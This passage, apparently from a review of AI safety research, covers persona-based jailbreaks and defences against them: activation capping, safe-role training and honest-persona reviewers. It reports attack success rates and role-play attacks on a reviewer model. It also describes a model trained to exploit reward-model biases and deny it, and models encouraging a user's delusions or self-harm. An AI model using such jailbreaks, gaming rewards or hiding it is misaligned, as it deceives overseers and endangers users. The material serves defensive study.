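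Developers could also use personas to build probes. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, recorded two small Llama models playing honest and deceptive characters, such as a fact-checker and a spin doctor. They then trained probes only on the main directions along which the characters differed. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than ordinary ones. The researchers had similar results for flattery but did not test dangerous instructions.

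### Circuit breakers share the persona's weights

A circuit breaker changes the weights that the model uses for every persona. If its training examples are mostly in one persona's voice, how well it disrupts harmful output could depend partly on that voice. The published tests do not break down results by persona.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a related intervention that strengthens refusal inside the model. Under role-play, the model would start to refuse, then drift back towards harmful content because of the character in the prompt. These attacks still succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 16.5% for fictional framing without a persona. Strengthening refusal further did not help, but also suppressing the persona worked much better on one model and partly on another.

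Circuit breakers target harmful content instead of refusal, so they may avoid this problem. But the result shows that a persona can add something to a model's activations that a defence against one direction doesn't affect.

### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test could go like this:

1. Collect 500 harmful requests on several subjects and write a harmless counterpart for each.
2. Put every request under 50 personas, from kindly teachers to villains. Add two controls, one with no added text and one with a scenario of the same length but no persona.
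3. Write one answer to each request and restate it in every character's voice. Have graders confirm that the technical content stays the same.
4. Set each detector's threshold once, on ordinary conversations, and keep it fixed.
5. Compare the catch rate and the false-positive rate across personas. For circuit breakers, let the model write its own answers and compare how often it gives harmful help.

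The third step matters because characters differ in what they say. If a pirate persona gives vaguer chemistry answers than a professor persona, a lower catch rate for the pirate may be correct. The scenario control matters because Chowdhury and colleagues found that a persona has little effect without the text around it.

If a safeguard's true catch rate is 90% and researchers test it with 500 requests per persona, random error would be about 2.6 percentage points either way for each persona. Among 50 personas, two or three would stand out by luck at the usual 5% level, so the researchers would need to retest the worst ones on new requests. The worst confirmed result would matter more than the average across personas, because an attacker can choose the persona.

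Much of the material for testing this already exists. For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers had Qwen 3 32B play 275 roles and then asked it 440 harmful questions after each of 2,750 opening exchanges, about 1.2 million combinations. They recorded how often the answers were harmful. Running classifiers and probes on the same conversations would be a good start.

### Holding the model near the assistant

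The same paper proposes a defence that acts on the persona. To find the axis, the researchers wrote five system prompts for each role and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A language model checked whether each answer was in character. The researchers then averaged the activations over the answers that were, which gave one list of numbers for each role. They did the same for the default assistant. The axis at each layer is

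v = (average for the assistant) − (average for all fully played roles)

A separate statistical method, which looks for the direction along which the roles differ most, found a similar line in all three models.

A model's position on this line is related to harm. Persona jailbreaks got harmful responses from Qwen, Llama and Gemma 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a jailbreak. Pushing activations towards the assistant reduced harmful responses, often because the model continued the conversation but gave harmless advice.

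A constant push would also affect conversations that don't need it. The researchers therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation h only if it falls too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activation h along the axis, with v scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v is (1, 0), τ is 5 and h is (2, 7). Its position is 2, which is 3 too low, so capping adds 3 along the axis and gives (5, 7). An activation of (6, 7) would stay as it is. Capping never changes the second number, so it leaves what the model represents in other directions unchanged.

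The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their role-play data, which is roughly the assistant's average. Changing a single layer was not enough. They got the best results by capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later part of each network.

With these settings, harmful responses to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. However, a 60% cut from rates like those above would still leave 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working. The researchers chose the settings based on results from these kinds of tests, which may make the method look better than it is, and they did not test it against attackers who knew about it. None of the four ability tests measures how well a capped model can play a villain for a novelist.

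### Harm that no weapons filter would catch

Capping is most useful for harm that comes from how the character treats the user. In long simulated conversations, models stayed close to the assistant persona while helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its consciousness. This happened even without a jailbreak attempt.

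In one of these conversations, Qwen encouraged a user's growing delusions after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. In another, Llama supported a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. A chemical-weapons classifier isn't designed to catch either conversation. When the researchers replayed the conversations with capping, Qwen responded more cautiously and Llama acknowledged the user's distress. These are selected examples with simulated users, so they show that capping can help but not how often it does.

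Distance from the assistant along the axis is a crude measure of danger. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gives harmful answers more often. Harmful personas that are close to the assistant may be a more serious problem. Consultants, analysts and researchers are close to it, and the role-play prompts that worked so well for Chowdhury and colleagues cast the model as a security professional. Capping might hardly affect such a persona, but a classifier could still detect the dangerous content.

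A kind persona isn't always a safe one either. In one example from *Persona Non Grata* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to plagiarise without getting caught when a system prompt gave it a prosocial persona. When the researchers created the same persona by changing the model's activations, it gave the advice enthusiastically.

### Training a safe role into the model

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, try to make a safe character part of the weights. Their method, published in October, has these steps:

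1. A language model writes a detailed profile of an honest, kind and competent fictional person.
2. It answers questions from personality and values questionnaires as that person would.
3. It turns many of the questions into everyday situations, such as meeting new neighbours, and answers those in character too.
4. The researchers add 240 refusals of harmful requests, also in character, and fine-tune the target model on everything.

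The profile itself is not in the training data. The model has to pick up the character from the answers.

For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same harmful requests. The table gives success rates for two kinds of attack. One uses "Do Anything Now" prompts, which are well-known jailbreaks that often rely on role-play. The other makes the model begin its answer by agreeing.

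| Model | Role-play prompts, plain refusals | Role-play prompts, safe role | Forced agreement, plain refusals | Forced agreement, safe role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1% | 13.7% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.9% | 1.5% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.2% | 27.0% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| LRC-4B | 59.7% | 48.4% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 51.3% | 55.3% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
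| Qwen 3 4B Instruct | 1.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

The safe role helped most when the attack skipped the usual opening refusal, which suggests that the role affects more than the first few words. But on the last two models, which had already been through post-training, the safe role did worse than plain refusals against role-play. This is a serious limitation because the models people use have also been through post-training.

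Safe-role training also caused fewer false refusals. Llama fully answered 54% of the harmless questions in XSTest after safe-role training and 30% after training on plain refusals, though both rates are too low for a commercial product.

When the researchers put the profile in LRC-4B's system prompt without any training, the average attack success rate fell from 37.2% to 33.0%, compared with 18.8% after safe-role training. An attacker's instructions can compete with a role in the prompt, while a trained role is part of the model before it reads any prompt. The trained role is still a persona, though, and Su and colleagues showed that further training can install a malicious one just as well.

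A second persona can also be used to check the first. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an "honest persona" in a small set of extra weights that stay off until the main model has answered. They tested it on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit hidden biases in its reward system and deny doing so. The honest persona identified 96.6% of the affected answers, compared with 46.1% for ordinary Llama, which could only read the text.

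A content filter is unlikely to catch this kind of misconduct, because the answers look harmless. The reviewer withstood 30 jailbreak attempts that targeted only the main model, but attempts aimed at the reviewer itself succeeded after about four tries on average. Most of the successful ones used role-play about hypnosis.

### What does elicited behaviour tell an assessor?

When a model playing a fictional chemist answers a question that it refused as the assistant, one view is that the answer counts as a risk of the system, because somebody managed to get it. Security testers treat other software this way. If a strange input makes a server reveal its passwords, the server has a flaw, even if it normally keeps them secret.

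Taken literally, this view makes almost every system look equally bad, because experts with enough time have broken nearly all of them. It needs to account for how much effort an attack takes and how much the answer adds to what the attacker already had. If the prompt contained the dangerous facts and the model only rephrased them, the output is weak evidence of risk.

The other view is that a model's answer mainly reflects the prompt. Models that gave harmful responses to most persona jailbreaks rarely did so when asked plainly, and a model that plays a convincing villain on request is following instructions. This fits the idea of role-play that Shanahan and colleagues defend. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences that stayed the same under every persona. Such preferences might have pointed to a single underlying agent.

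But the prompt can't account for everything. It may ask for a synthesis route, but the model supplies the chemistry. In the long emotional conversations, nobody asked for the harmful behaviour. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that post-trained models' preference for harmless tasks also affects how they predict the user's messages, so some of what post-training teaches seems to extend beyond the assistant's own messages.

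The two views are easier to reconcile if we ask what the evidence is for. As evidence of what a user can get from a system, the chemist's answer is nearly conclusive. As evidence of what the model tends to do by itself, its value depends on a ratio:

P(behaviour | hostile model) / P(behaviour | harmless model)

To use invented numbers, if a prompt orders the model to play a blackmailer, a hostile model might comply 95% of the time and a harmless one 90%, a ratio of about 1.06. An assessor who started with a 1% estimate of the chance that the model was hostile should barely change it after seeing the model comply. If the model instead threatens a user during an ordinary coding task, and a hostile model does this once in 1,000 tasks and a harmless one once in 100,000, the ratio is 100. The same assessor should then raise the estimate from 1% to about 50%.

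A test report should include the prompt along with the behaviour, and state whether the test is meant to assess the system's safeguards or the model's own tendencies. Role-play tests are good for assessing safeguards, but long, ordinary tasks in which nobody asks for bad behaviour reveal more about the model's tendencies.

### When the filters are absent

An assessor who tests only the public service learns little about the model without its filters. People may use the same weights in several settings:

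| Setting | Classifiers and probes | Refusal training, circuit breakers and safe roles |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | On | On |
| Approved users | Looser or off for some subjects | On, if the weights are the same |
| Stolen or published weights | Absent unless the new owner adds them | Present until further training removes them |

Activation capping belongs with the classifiers here, because it runs in the software around the model and a thief could simply leave it out.

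The second row already describes Anthropic's partners who use Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. The model's own behaviour matters much more for them, because no cyber classifier will stop it if it drifts into a hostile character during an authorised test of a company's network.

Even rare access to an unguarded model can account for much of the total risk. Suppose the public service gives harmful help on 1% of malicious attempts and the bare model on 80%, and that 2% of all attempts reach the bare model. The overall success rate is

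0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 80% = 2.58%

The bare model then accounts for 62% of the successes. Halving the public service's failure rate would lower the total to 2.09%, while halving the share of attempts that reach the bare model would lower it to about 1.8%. For a developer in this position, protecting the weights and choosing trusted users carefully would reduce harm more than a better filter.
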